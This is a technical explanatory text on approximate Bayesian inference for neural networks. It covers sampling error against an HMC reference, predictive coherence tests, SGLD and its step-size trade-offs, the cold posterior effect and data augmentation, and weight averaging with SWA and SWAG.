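Suppose A is the correct class. The true model average has a log loss of −log 0.7, or 0.36. With probability 0.3⁵ = 0.0024, all five samples miss A. The loss is then 13.8 if each sample gives A a probability of one in a million, and infinite if rounding has turned that probability into zero.

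The usual cost of having few samples follows from a short expansion. Let p be the probability that the true model average gives to the correct class. Write the average over S independent exact samples as p(1 + δ), where δ is its relative error. Then

−log[p(1 + δ)] = −log p − δ + δ²/2 − …

The mean of δ is zero, because exact samples are right on average. The mean of δ² is Var(p)/(S·p²), where Var(p) is the variance of the correct class's probability from one sample to the next. The expected extra log loss is therefore approximately

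Var(p)/(2S·p²)

In the example, Var(p) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which gives a penalty of 0.043 for five samples and 0.004 for fifty. The variance of a probability with mean p is at most p(1 − p), so the formula gives at most (1 − p)/(2Sp). This bound is useful when nobody has measured the variance.

The approximation fails when δ is not small, which happens when the samples disagree strongly, p is low or S is small. For five samples with A correct, the actual penalty is 0.082 if the samples that favour B give A a probability of one in a million. This is about twice what the formula gives. If B is correct instead, p is 0.3 and the formula gives 0.23, but the actual penalty is 2.05 because 17% of the time none of the five samples favours B. The formula is least reliable on inputs where the correct label has low probability, and these contribute heavily to the total log loss. The formula also assumes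 independent samples, so for a chain, S should be the number of independent samples that would carry the same information.

The log-loss penalty shrinks as 1/S, but total variation shrinks only as 1/√S. Going from five samples to fifty cuts the formula's penalty by a factor of ten but the expected total variation by a factor of only 3.4. A plot of log-likelihood against the number of networks can therefore look flat while the predictions are still some way from the model average, which matters for any rule about when to stop sampling.

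### Comparing equal numbers of samples

To avoid blaming a method for sampling error, compare its S samples with S samples from the reference run:

1. Draw S networks at random from the reference run, spread over all its chains, and average their predictions.
2. Measure the agreement and total variation between this average and the average of the remaining reference samples.
3. Repeat with new draws, perhaps 100 times, to find the typical score and its spread.
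4. Score the method's S networks against the full reference and compare.

The second step leaves the drawn networks out of the reference because including them in both sets would make the distance look too small. This effect is negligible when 5 of the 720 networks are drawn. With 240 drawn, the overlap would shrink the expected distance by about a third if the samples were independent.

If the method's samples are about as far from the reference as the reference draws are, sampling error alone could explain the distance. If they are clearly further away, the excess is usually method error.

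A method can also get closer to the reference than the same number of exact posterior samples would, but this doesn't prove that it samples the posterior well. In the example, a single network that gave A a probability of exactly 0.7 would match the reference perfectly, whereas one exact posterior sample has an expected total variation of 0.42. Methods whose networks vary less than posterior samples have less sampling error, which can more than offset their method error when S is small. Adding samples from the method until its distance from the reference levels off isolates the method error. This is possible with SGLD and SWAG, but not with SWA.

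No published study appears to have run this comparison on the released HMC samples. Izmailov and colleagues compared methods using very different numbers of networks: 900 for each SGLD run, 180 for a version with momentum and a cyclical learning rate, 50 for deep ensembles and one for ordinary training. They came closest to a control when they compared one HMC chain with the other two, but that shows only how close 240 HMC samples come, not five or fifty. Sharma and colleagues also used sets of 240 when they resampled a single chain.

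Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, used the released HMC samples to score many methods on CIFAR-10. They drew 50 sets of weights from methods such as SWAG, while their ensembles generally had five members. They compared every method with the full HMC prediction but didn't score a small set of HMC samples the same way. Some of the distance they measured for the deep ensemble could therefore be sampling error.

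Wilson, Lotfi and colleagues ran a competition in 2021 in which teams tried to match HMC's predictions. The winning entries all used approximations that covered several peaks of the posterior. This is good evidence that covering several peaks helps, but ranking entries against the full reference doesn't show how much closer an entry would get with more samples.

The missing control would take little computation. The probabilities that 720 networks assign to the ten classes for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images take up 288 megabytes, at four bytes per probability. Once these have been calculated, drawing small sets of networks and averaging their probabilities takes almost no time.

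### Why good test scores do not show a faithful posterior

In the first section's hypothetical case, a sampler with a slight bias towards the correct label scored better than exact sampling. Real approximations can score better for the same reason.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, demonstrated this on problems small enough to plot. They compared ten methods with HMC runs of 50,000 iterations, using a network with 50 hidden units for regression. They averaged 500 samples for each prediction, so too few samples can't explain much of the differences.

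In one regression task, the training data had a gap between −1 and 1. HMC's predictions became more uncertain there, as they should when many functions fit the data on either side. Probabilistic backpropagation, a method that approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, gave the same mean prediction with far less uncertainty. Its test log-likelihood was better, at −0.25 compared with −0.42 for HMC, because the test data in the gap happened to lie close to the mean and HMC had spread probability over values that didn't occur.

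Yao and colleagues built a second regression task in which the prior suited the data, so that test scores should be a better guide to the quality of the approximation. They were, but only roughly:

| Method | Prediction error | Log-likelihood | Share of data inside 95% intervals | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
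| SGLD | 0.86 | −3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |

Stochastic-gradient HMC matched HMC on coverage and had a slightly higher log-likelihood, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Its intervals were 46% wider, which can't be seen from those two measures alone. SGLD predicted the mean almost as well as HMC but greatly underestimated the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, SGLD's predictions were slightly less confident than HMC's, so the direction of its error evidently depends on the problem and the settings.

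On CIFAR-10 too, a method with better test scores can be further from the HMC reference. In Seligmann and colleagues' comparison, the deep ensemble had an accuracy of 94.4% and a log-likelihood of −0.174, compared with HMC's 90.3% and −0.320, but its total variation from HMC was 0.144. MultiiVON, an ensemble of Gaussian approximations, did worse than HMC on both scores, with 88.1% and −0.388, yet its total variation was only 0.107, tied for the lowest in the comparison.

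Staber and Da Veiga (2022) also found, on regression tasks, that some algorithms predict very well but give poor estimates of their uncertainty. Test scores are still useful. Yao and colleagues recommend log-likelihood for choosing between models, and a user who only wants good predictions may prefer the deep ensemble.

### Testing a method without a reference

Few problems have a long HMC run to compare with. An alternative is to check whether a method's predictions change as exact Bayesian predictions would when new data arrive. Let z be labels that nobody has observed yet, for some chosen inputs. Exact Bayesian predictions satisfy

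Σ_z p(y|x, D, z) p(z|D) = p(y|x, D)

If we draw imaginary labels from the model's own predictions, update the model on them, and average the updated predictions over many such draws, we get back the original prediction. We expect this property, called predictive coherence, because imaginary labels contain no new information.

If two networks have posterior probabilities of 70% and 30%, and give label A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on some image, their weighted average is 0.696. If we then imagine learning the label of another image just like it, Bayes' rule raises the average to 0.986 if that label is A and lowers it to 0.033 if it is B. Weighting these two results by the current probabilities of A and B, 0.696 and 0.304, gives 0.696 again. An approximate method that moved to 0.99 after an A but only down to 0.20 after a B would average 0.750, so imaginary data would have made it more confident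 in A.

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested SWAG, SGLD, variational inference (which fits a simple distribution to the posterior) and the Laplace approximation (which fits a Gaussian around a trained network) on artificial regression problems and real image classification tasks. They found strong evidence that these common methods violate three properties of exact Bayesian updating: consistent updates, memory of old data and predictive coherence. According to the paper's summary for general readers, the methods can behave as if they had received new data when they had not.

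Consistency and memory both follow from Bayes' rule. If data arrive in two independent batches, D₁ and D₂, then

p(w|D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂|w) p(w|D₁)

The posterior after the first batch becomes the prior for the second, and the result is the same as training on both batches at once. The old data are no longer needed, because p(w|D₁) contains all their information about the weights. An approximation to p(w|D₁) loses some of that information, and later batches can't restore it. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves, under stated assumptions, that exact Bayesian updates do not forget, and notes that the proof does not extend to approximate methods such as variational inference and the Laplace approximation.

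*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pituk and colleagues checked coherence by comparing scores on test data before and after updating on imaginary labels. A systematic change in the scores reveals a violation of coherence, but unchanged scores don't rule one out, because quite different predictions can get similar scores.

Reason and colleagues instead compare the predicted distributions themselves. They repeatedly draw imaginary data, update the model and record how its prediction moves. Their incoherence ratio is

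Ψ = (squared average shift) / (variance of the shifts around that average)

Ψ is zero for exact updating. At Ψ = 1, the systematic shift and the scatter contribute equally to the movement. The faulty method in the example has a Ψ of about 0.02. The measure needs no test labels or reference posterior, but every draw requires updating the model again, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.

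On eight real tabular data sets, exact methods had values of Ψ indistinguishable from zero. TabPFN, a network pretrained for tabular data, had the best log-likelihood on seven of the eight. On every classification data set, though, its Ψ was at least ten times that of a full Laplace approximation, so it was less coherent even though it was generally more accurate.

Incoherence can also change decisions. Reason and colleagues tested eight approximate models, including deep ensembles and Laplace approximations but not SWAG or SGLD, on choosing which data to label next. Two formulas that are equivalent under exact Bayesian updating led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. The formulas were more distorted in models with a higher Ψ, but the loss from each disagreement depended on the model's accuracy rather than on Ψ.

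A violation shows that a method does not update exactly, but a method can pass the test without being close to the reference. An exact sampler for a badly chosen prior would pass, and so would a model that ignored new data, since its predictions would never change. Pituk and colleagues are mainly warning about uses where the model keeps learning, such as choosing new data to label or training on one task after another. People who train a model once and then only use it to make predictions have less reason to worry.

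Using few samples also complicates this test. Five exact posterior samples give the right prediction on average, so they cause no systematic shift, but the predictions vary more than they would with fifty. This raises the denominator of Ψ and makes an incoherent method look better, so methods should again be compared at equal S.

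## Drawing samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

SGLD makes sampling practical by leaving out the two parts of HMC that take the most computation, the full-data gradient and the acceptance test. With a batch of 80 images out of 40,960, one SGLD step takes 1/512 of a pass through the data, while one iteration of the HMC reference run took 70,248 passes. But without those parts, a long enough chain is no longer guaranteed to draw from the right distribution.

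### The update and the procedure

Write U(w) for the negative log posterior, −log p(D|w) − log p(w), without its constant. SGLD estimates the gradient of U from a random batch of B of the N training examples, scaling up the batch's contribution so that the estimate is right on average:

ĝ = −∇log p(w) − (N/B) Σ ∇log p(y_i|x_i, w)

The update of Welling and Teh is then

w ← w − (ε/2) ĝ + √ε z, with z drawn from N(0, I)

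When the step size ε is very small, noise of variance ε balances the pull of the gradient, so the weights spread out as widely as the posterior does.

Training software usually minimizes the mean loss per example, so a learning rate of ℓ corresponds to ε = 2ℓ/N. With 50,000 training images and a learning rate of 0.1, ε is 0.000004, and each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 at every step.

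A run has four stages:

1. Start from random weights or a trained network, and choose B and ε.
2. Run a burn-in until the training loss and the predictions on held-out inputs stop trending.
3. Continue the chain and save a network at regular intervals.
4. Average the predicted probabilities of the saved networks.

On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues kept the step size constant at 10⁻⁶. They discarded the first 1,000 epochs and saved a network every 10 epochs for the next 9,000, which gave 900 networks per chain. Each chain takes as much computation as 20 of their ordinary training runs. They chose the step size based on validation accuracy, so they did not tune SGLD to match HMC.

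Welling and Teh instead shrink the step during the run, for example as ε_t = a(b + t)^(−γ), with γ above 0.5 and at most 1. The steps must sum to infinity, so that the chain can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum. The chain behaves like ordinary training early on and later becomes a sampler, without any change to the formula. Late steps are short and add little new information, so Welling and Teh weight each sample by its step size. Someone saving only a few networks can get the same effect by saving them at equal intervals of accumulated ε. In the graduate textbook *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*, Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024) report that shrinking steps are uncommon in practice and present the algorithm with a constant step.

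### Where the method error comes from

The update approximates a continuous motion that has the posterior as its long-run distribution. Finite steps overshoot, and without an acceptance test nothing corrects this. Fearnhead and colleagues compared Langevin sampling with and without the test on a two-dimensional Gaussian posterior, using full-data gradients for both. The version without the test was more accurate with little computing time, but its error stopped falling with more time, while the version with the test kept improving. Leaving out the test saved only about half the work per step, because both versions needed the full gradient.

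Most of SGLD's saving in computation therefore comes from the small batches, which cause the other part of the method error. If the gradient estimate has variance v, each step adds noise of variance ε²v/4 on top of the intended noise of variance ε. The ratio of unwanted to intended variance is εv/4, so halving the step size ε halves this ratio. Welling and Teh recommend collecting samples only once it is well below 1 in every direction. When Fearnhead and colleagues ran SGLD on their Gaussian posterior with batches of 1% of the data, the samples had the right mean but were spread too widely.

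Control variates can reduce v. The user computes every example's gradient once at a trained solution, then uses batches to estimate only how the gradients have changed since. Near the solution, this reduces the bound on the variance by a factor of about N. But the bound grows with the squared distance from the solution, and far away the variance can exceed that of the simple estimate. The technique is therefore less attractive for a neural network chain meant to travel far.

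### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the posterior of a single weight is Gaussian with mean zero and U(w) = hw²/2. The curvature h is the inverse of the posterior variance. One SGLD step multiplies the weight by 1 − εh/2 and adds noise with a total variance of ε + ε²v/4. In the long run the variance s² must stay the same from one step to the next:

s² = (1 − εh/2)² s² + ε + ε²v/4

Solving for s² gives

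s² = (1 + εv/4) / (h(1 − εh/4))

The correct variance is 1/h. The numerator contains the minibatch error and the denominator contains the error from finite steps. Both errors make the samples too spread out. The variance becomes infinite at εh = 4, and the chain diverges with larger steps.

Neighbouring samples have a correlation of ρ = 1 − εh/2. For estimating a mean, (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 4/(εh) − 1 steps are worth one independent draw. In the table, h = 1 and v = 0, so the correct variance is 1. The last two columns give the typical error in the posterior variance estimated from all steps after burn-in.

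| Step size ε | Variance sampled | Correlation of neighbours | Steps per independent draw | Error after 100 steps | Error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 39 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In a short chain, small steps draw from nearly the right distribution but produce almost no independent samples, while large steps produce many samples from the wrong distribution. With 100 steps, the middle step size works best even though its distribution is 14% too wide. With 10,000 steps, the smallest step size works best by a wide margin.

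The same trade-off holds more generally. According to Fearnhead and colleagues, the mean squared error of an SGLD estimate after n steps of size ε is at most a constant times ε² + 1/(nε). This bound is smallest when ε is proportional to n^(−1/3), so a chain eight times as long should use steps half as large. The bound then falls by a factor of four, whereas exact sampling would reduce the mean squared error by a factor of eight.

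In a neural network, h and v differ from one direction in weight space to another. Where the data determine the weights well, h is roughly N times the variance of one example's gradient, an approximation that Welling and Teh also use. The variance of the batch estimate is N²/B times the variance of one example's gradient, so v is about (N/B)h. If minibatch noise inflates the sampled variance by a fraction a = εv/4, one independent draw takes about (N/B)/a steps, or 1/a epochs. Whatever the batch size, an independent draw therefore takes about ten epochs at 10% inflation and about a hundred at 1%.

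With Izmailov and colleagues' settings, N/B is 512. If their step size is the ε used here, a direction with curvature 780 has 10% too much variance and gives an independent draw every ten epochs. At curvature 7,800, the variance is twice the correct value and an independent draw takes one epoch. Where only the prior constrains the weights, the curvature is 5, the inverse of the prior variance, and an independent draw takes about 1,560 epochs. A chain of 9,000 epochs would then yield about six independent values of such a weight, although it saved 900 networks. (If their step size means ε/2, the number is about twelve.) Predictions on familiar inputs depend mostly on the well-determined directions, so the 900 sets of predictions are probably equivalent to many more than six independent draws, but certainly to far fewer than 900 if the Gaussian picture is roughly right for the other directions.

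### Momentum and preconditioning

SGLD's path is a random walk, which revisits the same ground many times. Stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC) keeps a running momentum, so that the weights continue in the same direction for a while. In the notation of ordinary training, with momentum coefficient β and ∇L̂ for the batch gradient of U/N, it is

m ← βm − ℓ∇L̂ + √(2(1 − β)ℓ/N) z, then w ← w + m

Setting β to zero gives SGLD, and removing the noise gives SGD with momentum.

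In the example with h = 1, v = 0 and ε = 0.1, a momentum of 0.6 cuts the steps per independent draw from 39 to 16 and reduces the sampled variance from 1.026 to 1.016. The gain grows as the step size shrinks relative to the curvature. At ε = 0.001, a momentum of 0.956 cuts the steps per independent draw from 3,999 to 177.

However, momentum also accumulates minibatch noise. It multiplies the inflation εv/4 by 1/(1 − β), a factor of ten at β = 0.9, and reduces the number of steps per independent draw by about the same factor. Momentum therefore helps no more than a larger step would when minibatch noise is the main error. It is most useful in flat directions with little gradient noise, where SGLD is slowest.

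Preconditioning gives each weight, or group of weights, its own step size. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. We then need ε = 0.001 to keep the variance error at 2.6% in the steep direction, but at that step size the flat direction takes 3,999 steps per independent draw. If we multiply the gradient by a matrix M that rescales the directions and draw the noise with covariance εM, both directions can produce an independent draw every 39 steps.

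If M changes continually with the weights, the update needs a correction term, which takes a lot of computation and is commonly omitted by users. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, avoided the need for this term by estimating one scale per layer from 32 batches and holding it fixed for an epoch.

### Why cycles suit a small number of networks

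A cyclical schedule lowers the step size from its maximum to nearly zero along a cosine curve over L steps, then resets it to the maximum and repeats. The large steps early in each cycle move the chain away from the last saved network. The extra spread they cause shrinks as the steps get smaller, and the user saves one network at the end of each cycle.

In the one-dimensional example, ten steps at ε = 1 followed by forty at ε = 0.1 produce a final weight with a variance of 1.03 and a correlation of about 0.0001 with the weight fifty steps earlier. Fifty steps at ε = 0.1 would give nearly the same variance but leave a correlation of 0.08, and reaching 0.0001 at that step size would take about 175 steps in total.

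This arrangement suits someone who will keep few networks, because only the weights they save need to be accurately distributed, whereas averaging over every step requires accuracy throughout the chain. Wenzel and colleagues ran 1,500 epochs on CIFAR-10, began sampling at epoch 150 and saved one network per 50-epoch cycle, which gave 27 networks.

The small-step phase has to last long enough for flat directions to lose their extra spread, which happens slowly. If a cycle ends too early, the saved network still carries the error of the large steps. Cycles also don't guarantee that the chain reaches a new basin. Sommer and Rügamer argue that exploring one region after another becomes increasingly inefficient in high dimensions because successive samples are strongly correlated. They recommend starting many chains in parallel from separately trained networks. Someone who wants ten networks and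 has several processors can reasonably run ten short chains instead of ten cycles, in which case the starting points provide much of the variety.

### Temperature as a setting

Replacing the noise √ε z with √(εT) z, where T is the temperature, makes the sampler target the posterior raised to the power 1/T. Setting T to 1 gives the Bayesian posterior. A posterior with T below 1 is called cold, and is equivalent to counting every training example 1/T times and multiplying the variance of a Gaussian prior by T. As T approaches zero, SGHMC becomes ordinary training with momentum, and Marek and colleagues point out that the cold posterior approaches a deep ensemble.

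In the Gaussian example, the sampled variance becomes

s² = (T + εv/4) / (h(1 − εh/4))

Minibatch noise acts like extra temperature. The correlation between neighbouring samples doesn't depend on the temperature T, so lowering T narrows the distribution without making the chain move through it any faster.

Cooling reduces sampling error. At T = 0.25 the variance of the weight is a quarter of its value at T = 1, so the average of 5 samples varies as little as the average of 20 would without cooling. But the samples come from a distribution half as wide as the posterior, and drawing more of them doesn't correct the width.

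Researchers can easily set the temperature by accident. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that used cold posteriors with stochastic-gradient samplers. In one, a programming mistake set the temperature to 1/√N. In another, the original code cooled the posterior inadvertently. In a third, counting the data five times to allow for augmentation lowered the temperature. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a Bayesian neural network performed well at T = 1.

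### Do cold posteriors help because samples are few?

Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text network on IMDB at many temperatures T. On CIFAR-10, the model average at T = 1 was worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way, and temperatures below 0.1 improved both accuracy and log loss. Even T = 0.0001 gave better results than T = 1. On IMDB, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

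One possible explanation is sampling error. At T = 1 the networks differ a great deal, so an average over a few of them is noisy, and cooling might help only by making them more alike. In that case, enough samples would make T = 1 competitive. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by fitting the log loss of S networks to

C(S) = C(∞) + a₁/S + a₂/S²

for S of 20 or more, and extrapolating to an unlimited number. The a₁/S term has the same form as the penalty for few samples derived in the previous section. At T = 1 on CIFAR-10, the estimated limit was 0.341. More samples would have improved the prediction, but not enough to catch up with the cold posteriors. For comparison, when Izmailov and colleagues reran the same sampler at T = 0.1, a single chain reached 0.282.

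The extrapolation is good evidence against the sampling-error explanation, provided the saved networks come from a chain that mixes well. If the chain stayed in one part of the posterior, C(∞) would be the limit for that part only. The result also applies only to ensembles of 20 or more. With five networks the penalty is much larger, and a temperature somewhat below 1 might improve predictions just by reducing sampling error.

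The team also checked their sampling method for error. They generated small data sets from networks drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be optimal on average, and compared their sampler with HMC. The two methods agreed closely, and both did best at T = 1. The networks had one to three layers of ten units, and the sampler used full-data gradients. A set of reading notes with the same title as the paper, *How good is the Bayes posterior in deep neural networks really?*, reasonably questions whether the agreement carries over to realistic models and data.

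Wenzel and colleagues tested the effect of minibatch noise by varying the batch size from 32 to 256 on CIFAR-10. Cold posteriors (T < 1) performed better than T = 1 at every size, and the smallest batches, which have the noisiest gradients, gave the best log loss. It is therefore unlikely that T = 1 did badly merely because minibatch noise raised the chain's effective temperature above 1.

They found no fault in the sampler large enough to explain the effect, so they suspected the prior. A network drawn from the N(0, I) prior tended to put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and larger networks had lower optimal temperatures.

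Marek and colleagues varied the prior's scale and the temperature separately, and found that confidence on the training images depended mostly on the temperature. At T = 1, confidence was low for every prior scale they tried. These later results count against the suggestion in the reading notes that tempering might work mainly through the prior. That suggestion was based on a two-class problem, where raising the likelihood to a high power shifts its curve sideways but barely changes its shape, so the reduced prior variance could be the more important change.

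### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation. They also tried both batch normalisation and filter response normalisation.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
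| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling improved every score with augmentation but made every score worse without it, regardless of the normalisation. On IMDB, the same code with its default settings reached 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% originally reported. The paper's own HMC runs on IMDB, at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, also gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood at T = 1.

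A 2022 study by Kapoor and colleagues explained the connection. As Marek and colleagues summarise it, the usual way of adding augmentation undercounts the data, which softens the likelihood and makes the network underfit. Suppose each image has K altered versions and every training step picks one at random. Over many steps, the chain responds to the average

(1/K) Σ_k log p(y | version k of x, w)

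so each version counts as 1/K of an observation. If the versions were K independent photographs, each should count fully, and T = 1/K would restore the likelihood's proper weight. Flipped and shifted copies carry less information than new photographs, so the appropriate correction is presumably smaller, and nobody can read it off from K.

Augmentation probably doesn't fully explain the cold posterior effect. Marek and colleagues cite work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect remained under a more principled treatment of augmentation. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also cites this result and concludes that it has been hard to pinpoint which conditions produce the effect. Other work links the effect to small training sets, which give the prior more influence.

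Another theory is that a cold posterior corrects for how people build benchmarks. CIFAR-10 contains only images whose labels are clear, so each label is stronger evidence than an ordinary likelihood assumes. The HMC runs are some evidence against this theory, because they used the same carefully labelled images without augmentation and did well at T = 1.

The dispute matters less to someone who only wants good predictions, because the best result in the table combines augmentation with T = 0.1. Augmentation raised accuracy by six to nine percentage points at T = 0.1, compared with about one point at T = 1. Removing it makes the standard posterior look better relative to the cold one, but also rules out the most accurate predictions.

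### Confident priors

Marek and colleagues tried to get the benefits of cooling at T = 1. Their starting point is that most labels in image benchmarks are correct, so a good model should be confident about its training images, and a Gaussian prior on weights has no setting that expresses this belief. A Dirichlet prior on the predicted probabilities p_k does:

log prior = (c − 1) Σ_k log p_k + constant

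For c below 1, this prior favours predictions that put nearly all the probability on one class. It fails when applied to a network's weights, because the density grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. The resulting posterior has no finite integral, so no sampler can draw from it. Kapoor and colleagues avoided this problem with an approximation, but Marek and colleagues show that the approximation also changes the likelihood. Marek and colleagues' own prior, DirClip, caps the density instead, and it nearly matched the performance of a cold posterior with data augmentation.

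DirClip is symmetric across classes, so it favours confident predictions of any class, including a wrong one. Early in a run, its gradient can also outweigh the likelihood's, though starting from a trained network stabilises the sampler. The team also constructed a prior that reproduces a cold likelihood in the limit of low temperature, but it has so many local peaks that sampling it directly is nearly impossible. For most users, a cold posterior remains the more convenient way to express confidence in the labels.

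Sommer and Rügamer (2026) attribute much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood, not to a flaw in the Bayesian target. The evidence supports this for the CIFAR-10 experiments, but it doesn't support attributing the whole effect to these causes, because the effect also appears under the more principled treatment of augmentation.

Approximating the long-run reference requires T = 1, no augmentation and the same prior as the reference. If the aim is to predict as well as possible, it makes sense to use augmentation and choose T on validation data, using the same number of networks as for the final predictions. The best temperature may depend on that number. A later section covers cooling on corrupted images.

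### Signs that a run has failed

A drifting loss is the easiest problem to spot. If the training loss is still rising or falling across the saved networks, either the chain has not finished its burn-in or the step size is so large that the weights are diverging. When a chain starts from a trained network, the loss should rise at first, because typical posterior samples fit the data less closely than a trained network does. An average over networks saved during that rise contains too little variety. The weights can keep moving long after the loss settles, so predictions on held-out inputs should also be checked for drift.

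If the saved networks are nearly identical, the steps are probably too small or the saves too close together. When the total variation between neighbours in the chain is much smaller than between networks from separate chains, the chain contains fewer independent samples than saved networks. Another sign is that averaging 50 networks scores hardly better than using one. Averaging near-identical networks gives overconfident predictions, which may be why SGLD underestimated uncertainty in one of the regression comparisons described earlier, even though it tends to spread samples too widely.

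Underconfident predictions suggest that the steps are too large. Izmailov and colleagues expect both the missing accept/reject test and minibatch noise to widen the sampled distribution as the step size grows, which fits their finding that SGLD was slightly less confident than HMC on CIFAR-10. One can check this directly by rerunning the chain with half the step size and twice as many steps between saves. If the predictions become clearly more confident, the original step size was adding method error.

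Wenzel and colleagues recommend two more precise checks, which measure the chain's temperature. For d weights, w·∇U(w)/d averages T over a correct chain. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 1, the average would be 1.33 instead of 1, which exactly matches the excess variance. With their form of momentum, mᵀM⁻¹m/d should also average T. For a layer of 1,000 weights at T = 1, a single value of this second quantity should fall between about 0.89 and 1.12 in 99% of cases. Both checks can detect a chain that is too hot or too cold in the region it is sampling, but a chain that never leaves its first basin can pass them.

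## Averaging weights (SWA) and fitting a Gaussian around the average (SWAG)

SGD keeps moving the weights if its learning rate stays high, even without SGLD's added noise, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. SWA averages the weights along this path, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to them. Neither method makes SGD sample from the posterior, so their method error depends on how closely the distribution of the weights SGD visits resembles the posterior.

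### The SWA procedure

A run of SWA has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way, for the full number of epochs or about three quarters of it.
2. Continue training with a learning rate that stays high, or one that falls and jumps back up in short cycles.
3. At the end of each epoch or cycle, add the current weights w to a running mean: w̄ ← (n w̄ + w)/(n + 1), where n is the number of snapshots already in the mean.
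4. If the network uses batch normalisation, pass the training data through the averaged network once to recompute the normalisation statistics.

The last step is necessary because the averaged network was never run during training, so it doesn't have these statistics yet. The only other overhead is storing one extra copy of the weights.

In the 2018 study that introduced SWA, Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-100. Ordinary training reached 80.82% accuracy. SWA reached 81.46% in the same number of epochs and 82.15% in 1.5 times as many. An ensemble of 6 to 12 networks saved during one run reached 82.27%, but each prediction required a forward pass through every network.

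They also trained the same kind of network from scratch at a fixed learning rate of 0.05 for 300 epochs. The individual networks along the path stayed at about 65% accuracy, but averaging their weights from epoch 140 onwards produced a network with 81.7% accuracy.

Weight averaging is now a common training technique. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested it on seven combinations of architecture and data set and found that it sped up training considerably and improved generalisation mildly. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) describes several variants for language models and cites a finding that averaging helps more when the learning rate is high and the snapshots are well spaced. These methods all aim to produce a single better network rather than to approximate the Bayesian model average.

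### Why averaging works within a basin but not across runs

Where the loss surface is shaped like a bowl, the loss at the average of several points is never higher than the average of their losses. If the bowl is quadratic and the snapshots are independent draws centered on its lowest point, averaging n of them divides the expected excess loss by n. This explains how averaging the weights of networks with 65% accuracy can produce a network with 81.7% accuracy.

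The averaged network is unlike a typical posterior sample, which lies far from the centre of the distribution. The average of 100 independent samples is only about a tenth as far from the centre. SWA therefore moves the weights towards the middle of the region, where the density is high but there is very little posterior mass.

Izmailov and colleagues found that SWA often had slightly higher training loss than ordinary training but lower test error. They explain this by a shift between the training-loss and test-error surfaces, so the weights that minimise one do not quite minimise the other. Ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a flat region, where a small shift can raise the error steeply. SWA's average lies nearer the middle, where the same shift has less effect. This explanation is plausible but not settled. The SWA study cites an argument by Dinh and colleagues that no known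 definition of sharpness can explain generalisation on its own.

Separate training runs usually end in different basins of the loss surface, and the surface between them is not shaped like a bowl. Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024), in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, trained five networks with 512 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Averaging the networks' predictions gave 98.7% accuracy, while averaging their weights gave 86.4%. When they first reordered each network's hidden units to match a common reference, the averaged weights reached 98.0%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from differences in how the networks' units were ordered.

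Snapshots from one run avoid this problem because training hardly changes the numbering of the hidden units. Xiao and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights, but with the hidden units of one network reordered. After training, the two networks still differed by almost exactly the same reordering. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes averaging as reasonable for nearby snapshots from one run but increasingly problematic for models that have diverged during separate fine-tuning.

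### Predicting at the mean and averaging predictions

The model average is a mean of predictions, whereas SWA averages the weights and predicts once. The results can differ greatly. For example, a model might have a single weight w, distributed as N(1, 1), and give class A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) for input x. For x = 4, predicting with the mean weight gives A a probability of 0.982, while averaging the predictions over the distribution of w gives 0.819. The average is lower because 16% of the distribution lies below zero, where the model favours class B.

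If class A occurs 81.9% of the time for such inputs, predicting 0.982 has an expected log loss of 0.74, compared with 0.47 for predicting 0.819. More training snapshots would not help, since they would only estimate the mean weight more precisely.

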